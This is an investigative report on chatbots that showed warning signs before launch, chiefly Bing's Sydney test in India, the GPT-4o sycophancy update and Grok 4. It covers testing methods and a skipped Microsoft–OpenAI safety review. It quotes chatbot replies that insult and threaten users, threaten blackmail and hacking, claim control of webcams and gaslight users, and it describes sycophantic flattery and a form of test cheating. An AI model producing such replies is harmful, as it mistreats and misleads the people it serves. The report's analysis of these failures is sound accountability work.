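# Warning signs before chatbot launches that became known only after public incidents

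## How a chatbot is tested before release, and what counts as a warning

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and within days users were publishing replies that included threats and a declaration of love for a New York Times columnist. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), a user in India had complained of much the same behaviour on one of Microsoft's own support forums on 23 November 2022, almost eleven weeks before the launch. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping firm Nomic drew attention to the post on 20 February 2023. The chatbot in the complaint was called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the Bing chatbot and its predecessors.

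A pre-launch warning sign is something observable before a release that pointed to a problem the public later saw, such as a user's complaint, a tester's doubt or an objection from staff. Bing is one of several chatbots that misbehaved in public and turned out to have shown such signs beforehand. Developers also give assurances, which are public statements that they have tested a product or that it is safe enough to release. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes one about Bing from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had together studied the technology's potential harms. When a warning surfaces after such a statement, whether it shows that the testing was poor or the assurance insincere depends on where in the release process it arose, who saw it and what they did about it.

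### The path to release

Developers differ in how they order and name their testing steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's steps in detail. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

Testing usually begins with offline evaluations, which are tests run on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees the model. OpenAI has such sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Because the prompts stay the same, a developer can compare one model with the next. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), reusing a set of harmful single-turn requests that it had used for two earlier models. Such a set mainly tests for the problems its writers anticipated. A test made of single requests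 also cannot reveal behaviour that emerges only late in a long conversation, which is where Bing's replies went wrong.

Pre-release tests can also be too small to catch rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose each query has the same small chance p of producing a bad reply. The chance of at least one bad reply in n queries is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching the behaviour, while a million queries from real users will almost certainly produce it. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk at larger scales by sampling many replies to each test query, estimating how likely each query is to draw out the bad behaviour, and extrapolating from the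 riskiest few. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases they tried. A clean result on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare failures, but even a small test should catch common ones. Users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update almost at once, so a test set of ordinary size would have produced many examples of it, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that scored it.

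*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, criticises conventional tests for covering too few uses, relying on prompts that are unrepresentative because they were chosen to be difficult, and often being recognisable to models as tests. The researchers instead took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the misbehaviour. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts did so 54% of the time on the same categories, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

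The method's forecasts are sometimes far off. For one form of cheating, which the researchers call calculator hacking, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. It also performs poorly on the rarest behaviours, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. *PosteriorBench* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that sampling enough conversations to catch a very rare behaviour soon becomes impractical. The teams that launched Bing in 2023 and updated GPT-4o in spring 2025 had none of this work available, so it would be unfair to judge them by it.

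In expert testing, experienced staff or outside specialists use a model in a free-form way before launch. OpenAI calls its internal form "vibe checks". Model designers spend long stretches with a candidate and judge whether its replies feel helpful, respectful and in line with the company's published principles. They can notice faults that nobody had thought to measure, which a fixed set of prompts will miss. However, their findings are the impressions of a few people and can be hard to defend when the model's test scores are good.

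In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly. For Bing this started in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI staff tried to draw harmful replies from GPT-4, the underlying model, with no added safeguards. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes several later rounds on the Bing product itself before the preview opened, along with stress tests by people who were not playing attackers. Microsoft distinguishes red teaming from measurement. A red team can establish that a failure is possible without showing how often it will happen.

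Failure to provoke bad behaviour is even weaker evidence, because a model's output varies between tries. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* reports that testers have to repeat their attacks, since one that fails at first may succeed later. To estimate how often harmful output occurred, Microsoft had experts write templates for conversations that might turn harmful, had a second program play the user, and had GPT-4 label the results. Because the templates were based on the experts' ideas of harm, this method could also miss failures nobody had imagined.

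In the next stage, a test deployment, the developer releases an unfinished product to a limited set of real users, for instance in one country. Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020. People use the product for their own purposes and for as long as they like, which scripted tests don't reproduce well. This can reveal a great deal, but only if someone reads the users' feedback. The Bing preview of February 2023 had a similar purpose. Microsoft learned from it that very long sessions could make replies repetitive or put them at odds with the intended tone, so it capped the number of exchanges per session.

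An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old, and the developer compares their ratings and usage. This shows which version people prefer, but it can barely detect faults that people enjoy, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the reply is false or harmful. OpenAI conceded that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. The company does not always run its checks in the order given here. For the GPT-4o update, the A/B test came before the vibe check, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

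After testing, someone has to sign off on the release. A test or concern is launch-blocking if it stops a release until someone resolves it, and at this stage which tests can block a launch matters more than how many the developer ran. At OpenAI in spring 2025, the blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while results on hallucination and deception served more to track progress. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes a central team that examines what product teams have done about risk, along with data from testing and red teaming. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its pre-deployment reviews by then covered every flagship model added to the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft also told the UK government that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds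 that trigger a review before a model's first release. The people who sign off can consider only the test results and concerns that reach them.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and known risks. It comes out after launch or, ideally, on the same day. A card may include unflattering results, such as the 43% dishonesty rate in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), measured on 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Outsiders can use a card to check which tests a developer ran and ask about missing ones, though the card itself doesn't catch failures. The developer decides what a card includes and which releases get one. OpenAI writes cards for "big new launches", and it considered the GPT-4o update too subtle even to announce in advance.

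### Four questions to ask of a warning

After almost any public failure, people look for someone who saw it coming, and they usually find a candidate. To assess each candidate, it helps to ask whether the warning existed before launch, was recorded, reached the people who decided, and pointed to the specific failure that followed.

Dates usually show whether a warning came before launch. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, had pointed out that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering political questions. This was a real fault, but his examples came from after the release, so they were not an advance warning. The launch date can also be disputed. GeekWire noted that Microsoft presented the 7 February release of Bing as a limited preview that would take it beyond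 internal testing. On that view, the February complaints were test results. The complaint from India came before the launch, whichever date is used.

A dated record is better evidence than a recollection, because a later failure may change how people remember their earlier doubts. The Bing complaint has such a record. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) linked to the thread on the day Schmidt pointed it out, and an archived copy survives although the forum is gone. The thread proves that a user complained in November, but not that the chatbot wrote every word she attributed to it, which Mollman could not independently confirm. The record on GPT-4o is more contested. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had opened a channel on Slack, the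 workplace messaging service, to discuss it. The messages in that channel would be better evidence than either account.

Outsiders often have the most trouble establishing whether a warning reached the people who decided on the launch. In a company with thousands of employees, some can know about a problem for months without anyone in charge of the launch knowing. The employee who answered complaints on the Microsoft forum asked one user whether the post was about Bing.

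A warning is useful to a release team when it describes a behaviour closely enough that someone could try to reproduce it, and many supposed warnings are not that specific. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Matsakis argued that executives should have known from such episodes that chatbots go wrong. That is a fair criticism of their general caution, but it would have applied equally to every chatbot launched since. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that the company had expected new challenges to emerge and had released Bing in stages for that reason, which shows that it foresaw trouble only in general terms.

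### Unseen, unreported and accepted failures

Accounts of these incidents often run three different situations together under the phrase "they should have known".

Sometimes nobody saw the failure before release. If the behaviour was rare, the tests may simply have been too small to reveal it, but if it was common, they didn't cover the situations where it occurred. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, put Bing in this group when he told the columnist that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right about the lab, since the complaint from India came from a test with real users.

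In other cases someone saw the failure but the decision-makers did not. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, first wrote that testing had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If he was describing his own knowledge accurately, the tests had found the problem but the finding had not reached him, which more red teaming would not have fixed.

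The remaining possibility is that the decision-makers knew about the problem and released the chatbot anyway. This bears most directly on whether an assurance was sincere, and it takes the most evidence to show. OpenAI has said that it weighed its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update against good scores and decided to launch. By its own account, though, the testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, which doesn't show that OpenAI knew it was releasing a model that flattered users.

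One incident can also belong to more than one group. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft against launching the Bing chatbot too early. If so, Microsoft's leaders may have missed the complaint from India but accepted a broader risk that OpenAI had raised with them.

The dates of the main cases are as follows.

| Case | Sign | Launch | Outsiders learn of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
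| Bing chatbot | 23 November 2022: complaint from a user in India | 7 February 2023 (limited preview) | 20 February 2023 |
| GPT-4o update | Before 24 April 2025: doubts among expert testers | 24–25 April 2025 | 2 May 2025, from OpenAI |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025: no system card | 9 July 2025 | At launch |

The Bing complaint was public from November onwards, but hardly anyone outside Microsoft knew to look for it. The doubts about GPT-4o were known only inside OpenAI until the company disclosed them a week after the rollout finished.

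Grok 4 does not fit the pattern. Musk presented the model late on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). By the next evening, Willison's *Grok 4* (2025) had noted that the model came without a model card. The missing card was therefore visible to any outsider on launch day, but it did not point to any particular failure. Outsiders could not see the details of any tests xAI had run. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The card that xAI later published, with figures on biological, chemical and hacking knowledge, is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

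## User complaints from Bing's test in India

The complaint about Bing came from a test deployment that Microsoft had begun in India in late 2020. In summer 2022, OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its next model, later released as GPT-4. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, wrote in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that the model was much more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT, and that seeing it led his team to explore using such a model in the search engine. The old test and the new product therefore overlapped in the second half of 2022, when the complaint appeared.

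### The forum thread

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft Answers, the company's support forum, that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it. After that, its replies were "very rude", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. When Gupta threatened to report the behaviour to Microsoft, the chatbot answered that this was useless, that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". A longer extract in Wikipedia's *Sydney (Microsoft Prometheus)* includes a fantasy in which the chatbot's creator was on a secret mission to expose Sophia. In another reply, which Willison quoted, the chatbot refused all feedback and called itself "perfect and superior".

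The thread also contains an argument about Twitter's ownership that Futurism dates to 5 December. Elon Musk had recently bought the company, but the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still its chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation. When the user offered one of Musk's tweets as proof, the chatbot dismissed it as a hoax.

A customer service representative replied on the forum that she was not sure she understood the post. Matsakis concluded that the representative seemed to have no idea what was going on.

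### The launch and the discovery of the post

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group on 7 February 2023 and planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. Microsoft's (2023) announcement described years of work to make its AI systems "responsible by design". The next day, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press story in which Bing mentioned without prompting that Microsoft had a search chatbot called Sydney. On the same day a user, Kevin Liu, published Microsoft's hidden instructions to the chatbot, which also used this old code name, so outsiders now had a name to search for.

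Screenshots of strange and hostile replies soon began to circulate, prompting Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, to test the chatbot himself on the evening of 14 February. He told The Ringer (2023) that the conversation lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and, Fortune (2023) reported, told him that his spouse did not love him. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) took back the praise he had given Bing a week earlier. The *Times* put the story on its front page. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply.

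On Monday 20 February, Ben Schmidt posted a link on Mastodon to Gupta's thread. He observed that Microsoft seemed to have tried Sydney in India and Indonesia and that some of the same problems had appeared there. A Twitter user passed the find on, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, and the next day it reached Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic about current AI. Marcus wrote in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* that he first took it for a hoax, then traced it through Mastodon to Microsoft's own website. Several technology outlets picked up the story from him.

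Marcus asked whether Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave, and The Decoder stated in its headline that it had. The thread alone shows only that a description of the problem was on a Microsoft website and that at least one customer service representative had read some of it. Schmidt interpreted the thread more cautiously and stressed how little the representative had understood.

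### How closely the complaint matched the later failures

The November replies resemble Bing's February replies partly in their wording. One of the November replies called the user "either ignorant or stubborn". In February, during an argument over a factual error, Bing called a user "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. The forum replies also repeat short parallel sentences, such as "You are wrong, and I am right. You are mistaken, and I am correct." Bing did the same in February when it told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* also noted the repeated sentence forms, along with the smiling emoji that ended most of Bing's replies.

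The chatbot also became hostile in similar situations in the India test and in February. In the dispute over Twitter, it had outdated information and treated the user's correction as dishonest. In February, Bing insisted to several people that the year was still 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they objected. Willison's early account of Bing included one such conversation from Reddit, under a heading about gaslighting. Threats to expose the chatbot drew hostility both times too. After Gupta proposed to report it, the chatbot responded with insults, and Bing told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its instructions, that he was a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality".

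Other February failures had no counterpart in the published parts of the thread. Nobody there reported that Bing had declared its love, threatened blackmail, or claimed to have taken control of its developers' webcams. *Bing Unbound* quotes the webcam claim, which Bing made to a reporter at The Verge. Some of the February incidents could not have happened in India. For example, a Reddit user found that Bing became very hostile when asked to look up articles about its leaked instructions, and Ars Technica independently confirmed this, but those articles did not exist in November.

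Gupta's complaint described only part of the behavior seen after launch, but it was specific enough to act on. Within a few minutes, a tester could have praised a rival product, corrected an outdated fact and threatened to report the chatbot. This test would probably not have produced the conversation with Roose, but it could have shown that the chatbot turned hostile in arguments. That would have been a reason to examine longer and more personal conversations before launch.

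### Whether the replies were genuine

Neither Futurism nor Mollman could verify the transcripts in the thread. When Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange, Microsoft did not comment on it and confirmed only that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

The dates make a forgery unlikely. Digital Trends checked the thread's history and found no edits to the original question or the replies. A forger in November would have had to guess the tone and phrasing of a product that Microsoft had not yet announced, eleven weeks before they appeared in the news. A user might still have made small changes before posting, but the overall behaviour is credible.

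A second user's complaint adds some support. The user reported having access to the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January and quoted the passage about being wrong and being right. The Decoder does not say when the user posted the complaint. It carries less weight than Gupta's post because the user may have written it after the launch, when the February stories could have influenced it.

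At least two people complained in the thread, and there may have been more. Matsakis quotes a user other than Gupta who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. This user may have been the second complainant or a third. Digital Trends also refers to "other users" without counting them. The 5 December message may not come from an additional person, because The Decoder attributes the argument about Twitter to Gupta. A reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter linked to a separate forum thread, apparently from 2021, that mentioned a Bing chatbot named Sydney. The comment pointed out the early use of the name but did not report any rudeness, so the thread does not count as another complaint of this kind.

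Windows Central pointed out that Gupta swore at the chatbot and grew more aggressive as the conversation went on. This makes the exchange a poor sample of ordinary use, but it does little to excuse the replies, because frustrated people swear at software and red teams are supposed to try this sort of provocation.

### Which model Gupta was using

Microsoft described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models", which distinguished the test in India from the product it launched. But according to Wikipedia's article, which cites Keach Hagey's reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*, Microsoft began testing a Sydney chatbot with an early form of GPT-4 in India in the winter of 2022, without the knowledge of OpenAI's board.

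The two accounts may both be accurate. Microsoft's sentence describes a feature whose testing began in 2020 and does not identify the model that was answering users in November 2022. The phrase "winter of 2022" is too vague to establish whether GPT-4 was in use by November 23. Ribas told the Associated Press in launch week that Sydney was an early prototype of the new Bing, tried in India and other smaller markets, according to a passage copied out by another of Marcus's readers. "Early prototype" suggests a closer relation than "earlier models" does. The similar wording also suggests a close relation but does not prove it, since two different models can sound alike if a developer gives them similar instructions or training.

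If Gupta was talking to an early GPT-4, Microsoft had received a complaint about a version of the model it was preparing to launch. If the model was older, the Bing team had some reason to expect its replacement to behave better, but the team would still have needed to check and could have used the complaint as a test.

### What Microsoft's executives said

Five days before the launch, Brad Smith published Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023). Matsakis cites it as an assurance that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology, but Smith's wording was narrower. Besides the joint study of potential harms, he mentioned only that staff had built ways to measure them and worked on reducing them. He gave two examples of risks that the early work had identified, which were that the model could reproduce stereotypes and invent convincing falsehoods. He did not mention Bing by name or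 the test in India, and he did not claim that the chatbot would stay polite in a long argument. A reader in February could still reasonably have taken the essay to mean that Microsoft had looked for the important problems and had them under control.

Microsoft had its own precedent in the 2016 Tay episode. Kevin Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that the episode had been a catalyst for the company, which then had to solve such problems to avoid repeating the mistake.

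Scott later told Roose that nobody could have discovered such things in the lab, and others at Microsoft made similar claims in writing. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that it could not build such a product "solely in the lab", and Ribas wrote that two weeks with real users had taught his team more than several months of lab work. These statements compare the lab with the public preview and leave out the test in India, where real users had been talking to Sydney for about two years.

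Mikhail Parakhin made the most specific claim, that there had been "literally zero negative feedback", and later conceded that it overlooked some cases. He made the claim on Twitter on Sunday 19 February, the day before Schmidt's post, and added that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year. When asked which markets, he said mostly India and Indonesia. He called the problem a genuine surprise and explained that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and "RAI issues", meaning responsible AI. The thread was not yet widely known when he made the claim, so it may plausibly have been an honest error.

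His claim is also hard to reconcile with the company's statement that insights from the Sydney tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing. They could both be true if Microsoft had used the tests to learn about accuracy, which it was already looking for feedback on, but not about tone.

### How the feedback got lost

Digital Trends notes that Gupta first asked inside the chat to give feedback and report the chatbot, which replied that Gupta could not report it to anyone. Because that reply was generated text, it did not show whether a reporting channel existed, but a user could easily have believed it. Gupta then went to a public forum, but others may well have given up.

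The forum was a poor route to the Bing team. Microsoft Answers handled questions about many products, and its representatives had to work out which product a post concerned before they could forward it. The user called the chatbot by a code name that Microsoft had not announced, and misspelled it in the title. A representative who knew nothing of the test could not tell that the post was feedback from it. To act on it, the representative who replied would have needed a list of current tests, which her reply suggests she did not have, and a person to send the post to.

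The team's priorities reduced the chance further. In an account that Microsoft published, Natasha Crampton recalled that staff had considered what harms the model might cause in web search and had worked out how to measure them "by November". Her example was hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, rather than the kind of hostility that Gupta described that same month. In April 2023 Microsoft said its new measures for Bing covered, among other things, attempts to bypass the chatbot's safeguards, harmful content and statements that its sources did not support. A reply that called a user doomed might have counted as harmful content, depending on how the graders defined the term, but a merely sulky or contemptuous reply could have passed all three measures.

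The failures were also concentrated in a small part of the traffic. Microsoft said they arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone.

Both reasons follow from the way Bing worked. For each reply, the system sent the model the user's latest message, the recent conversation, some search results and a set of standing instructions from Microsoft. An angry exchange therefore became part of the input for the next reply. If that reply was rude, it joined the input too, along with the user's reaction. The standing instructions stayed about the same length while the quarrel grew longer. Gupta's conversation, with insults on both sides, fits this explanation well.

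Few users had long conversations with Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, which announced the five-turn limit, reported that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In the first week of the preview, 71% of ratings for Bing's answers were a thumbs up, even though hostile transcripts were already spreading. These figures are from February, not from the test in India, but similar ones would have given the team there little reason to worry.

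Long sessions do not explain all of Bing's hostility. Bing threatened von Hagen when he asked for its opinion of him and it found his tweet through a web search. A limit on turns would be less effective against hostility that starts with a search result than against hostility that builds up over an argument.

### Why few complaints prove little

Parakhin treated the lack of complaints as a sign that the problem had not occurred, but this is weak evidence. In a hypothetical test of 200,000 sessions where 1 in 2,000 went badly, there would be 100 failures. If 1 in 100 affected users complained, the company should expect a single complaint.

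There may well be no complaints. The chance that all 100 affected users stay silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10 failures instead of 100, it would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Silence is thus only about two and a half times as likely with the safer chatbot as with the one that fails ten times as often, so it is modest evidence of safety.

The complaint must then reach someone who can use it. If, again for illustration, support staff pass on one complaint in five, each failure has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the team. The chance that the team hears of none of the 100 failures rises to about 82%, so its manager could report zero negative feedback in good faith.

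A public launch produces more bad conversations, even if the chatbot doesn't change, because more people use it. At the same failure rate of 1 in 2,000, two million sessions would produce 1,000 bad conversations. If 1 in 100 of those users posted a screenshot, ten screenshots would appear online, where journalists could find them and others could try to reproduce them. Roose began his own test after seeing such screenshots, so publicity also increases the number of people looking for failures.

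A single detailed complaint deserves attention because it can represent many unreported failures. In the first version of the example, it represents about 100 failures. If only 1 in 1,000 affected users complained, 1,000 failures would produce one complaint on average. The team can't tell from the complaint alone how many failures occurred, but it can look for other cases if it has kept records of the conversations.

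It also matters which conversations the team reads. With 100 failures among 200,000 sessions, someone who read 200 sessions chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one failure. If 1% of the sessions were long and all the failures occurred in those, 200 sessions chosen at random from the 2,000 long ones would contain about ten failures.

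## The safety review that the Bing test skipped

The people preparing Bing's launch could have learned of trouble in India through customer support or through a joint board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran to review advanced models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without going to that board first. Outsiders learned of this in June 2024, sixteen months after Bing's launch, and Microsoft at first denied it.

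### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies set up the board's review process in 2021, before any law required one. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper on AI safety policies for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. A model that crossed one of the agreed capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", presumably meaning its use in a further product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including results from red teaming and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The review also tried to establish what the model could do. Microsoft alone then reviewed the finished product to check that the added safeguards worked.

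Microsoft did not name the board's members in this description or explain how they reached a decision, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI's representatives could block a Microsoft release or only advise against it.

The trigger for a review is also ambiguous. A "first release" could mean the first time any member of the public uses a model, or the first time a company launches it as a product. Under the second reading, a small experiment in one country might not need a review. Microsoft's spokesman did not argue this when he eventually confirmed the test. He said that it had received approval later, which would have been unnecessary if the rule had not covered it.

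In the paper, dated 26 October 2023, about a year after the test in India, Microsoft told the British government that GPT-4 had been through the joint review and offered Bing Chat as an example of a careful launch. Neither passage mentioned the India test. Both may be literally true, because Microsoft maintains that GPT-4 had passed a review by the time of the public launch. But an official who read them would probably have assumed, wrongly, that no ordinary user had encountered GPT-4 before the review.

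### Microsoft's denial and correction

The claim about India came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. That June, he and other current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistle-blowers. He told Roose (2024) that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave the India test as his example.

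Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing in India contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, and that the board learned of it from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. The board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Kokotajlo's account is secondhand, so it would be fairly weak evidence on its own.

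Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The version of the story that NZ Herald republished still contains this denial and no correction.

After the *New York Times* published the story, Shaw sent a second statement. "After more research", he wrote, Microsoft had learned that Bing did run "a small flight", or limited test, in India that included some results from an early version of GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although they later received approval.

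Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places Microsoft's confirmation after a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026. That cannot be right, because a copy of Roose's article that a blog posted in June 2024 already includes Shaw's second statement. Microsoft corrected itself within weeks of its denial at most, nearly two years before the *New Yorker* article.

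Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations. Shaw's second statement covers only some of them.

| Kokotajlo's claim | Microsoft's first answer | Microsoft's second answer |
|---|---|---|
| The India test used an early GPT-4 | Denied | Confirmed, for a "small flight" |
| Microsoft had no prior approval from the board | Denied; a predecessor board had approved the early 2023 release | Confirmed |
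| The board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour | Disputed along with the rest | Not addressed in the statement that Roose quotes |
| The board did not stop the wider release | Disputed along with the rest | The tests received approval later |

The third claim bears most directly on whether the companies had a warning before launch. If it is true, reports of Bing's odd behaviour reached the joint board while there was still time to delay the wider release. Those reports, as well as an obscure forum thread, would then contradict Mikhail Parakhin's statement that testing had produced no negative feedback of this kind. However, the claim rests on Kokotajlo's second-hand account, and Roose does not report how many reports there were, what they described or when the board saw them.

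Shaw's correction also raises the question of which model Deepa Gupta was complaining about on the forum. A flight is an experiment in which a software company gives a new version to some of its users. If Bing mixed results from the early GPT-4 with results from older models, the insults Gupta reported could have come from either. Microsoft's February 2023 description of Sydney as a feature "based on earlier models" was therefore incomplete, but the correction does not show that GPT-4 wrote the replies in the thread.

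The first denial may have been an honest mistake by a spokesman who had not yet found the right people to ask. But the tests had already been approved, so someone in the joint review must have known about them, and Microsoft was one of the two companies in that review. Shaw's statement also ruled out every OpenAI model, an unusually broad denial for a company that had not finished checking. At the least, Microsoft gave a newspaper a firm answer about its own testing before it had established the facts.

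His mention of a "predecessor" board is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's paper, which dates the joint process to 2021. Perhaps the companies began with a looser arrangement and later formalized it. If so, the rules in late 2022 may have been vaguer than those Microsoft described to the UK government a year later, which would make a missed review easier to understand. The paper would also be a poor guide to how much protection the process offered at the time.

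### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, oversaw the company on behalf of the nonprofit that controlled it. The directors depended on the chief executive, Sam Altman, for much of their information. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, that Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test in India. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on the board, heard about it when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India.

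Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". An earlier press report, which Windows Central summarised, also said that Altman attended the meeting and did not pass on the information. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations in that report.

These accounts are not fully independent. Hilton had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo, and both reports of the meeting may come from the same few people. But they agree with Microsoft's correction on the central fact, that the test went ahead without a prior review, and Microsoft had no motive to invent that.

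Altman's silence is harder to interpret. It would be concealment only if he knew about the test and understood that Microsoft had skipped the review. According to Madhyamam's summary of the *New Yorker* article, nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which would partly excuse him. But the summary also says that OpenAI had advised against the test. Both claims could be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, and neither fits easily with Kokotajlo's account, in which the safety board learned of the test from reports about users. Since the summary also gets the date of Microsoft's correction wrong, it is not strong evidence for or against Altman.

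The episode shows that the directors had no dependable way of learning about a skipped review. McCauley heard of this one because an employee happened to speak to her on her way out. If the employee had assumed she already knew, McCauley might have learned of it much later or never.

The India test was only one of several reasons why directors came to distrust Altman. The board dismissed him in November 2023, about a year after the test, saying publicly that he had not been consistently candid. He returned within days. Helen Toner, another director, later said that a different episode had brought the situation to a crisis. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman had lied to other directors in October 2023 to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic's. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request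 for comment.

### OpenAI's warning about the launch

OpenAI also had doubts about the public launch, but Microsoft went ahead. In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing. According to a news agency summary in Lokmat Times, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI cautioned that reducing the "inaccurate and strange responses" might take time.

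This warning was more useful than a general reminder that chatbots misbehave. It was specific to the product and the model, and "strange" is a fair if mild description of what users saw in February. OpenAI also gave it to the company that controlled the launch, whereas Gupta's complaint reached only a support forum. But a tester would not have known what to try from a phrase like "strange responses", which could describe either a threat to a user or a rambling answer. The warning also became public four months after Bing's failures, when both companies had an interest in how people divided the blame between them.

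Microsoft defended the launch by saying that it had expected problems and released Bing in stages for that reason. This addresses part of the warning, but it does not explain why the company preferred to find the faults in public when its partner had advised it to take longer.

The warning is also awkward for OpenAI because, if Shaw was right that a joint body approved the early 2023 release, OpenAI helped approve a launch it had advised Microsoft to slow down. The people who gave the warning may not have reviewed the model, or the reviewers may have considered strange replies an acceptable risk for a preview. Either way, nobody at OpenAI blocked the launch over the concern.

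### Two disputes over later approvals

Twice more, people at OpenAI disputed what Altman had told them about the safety board. In the first dispute, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved new features for GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and, according to Keach Hagey's reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*, found that the safety board had not approved all of them.

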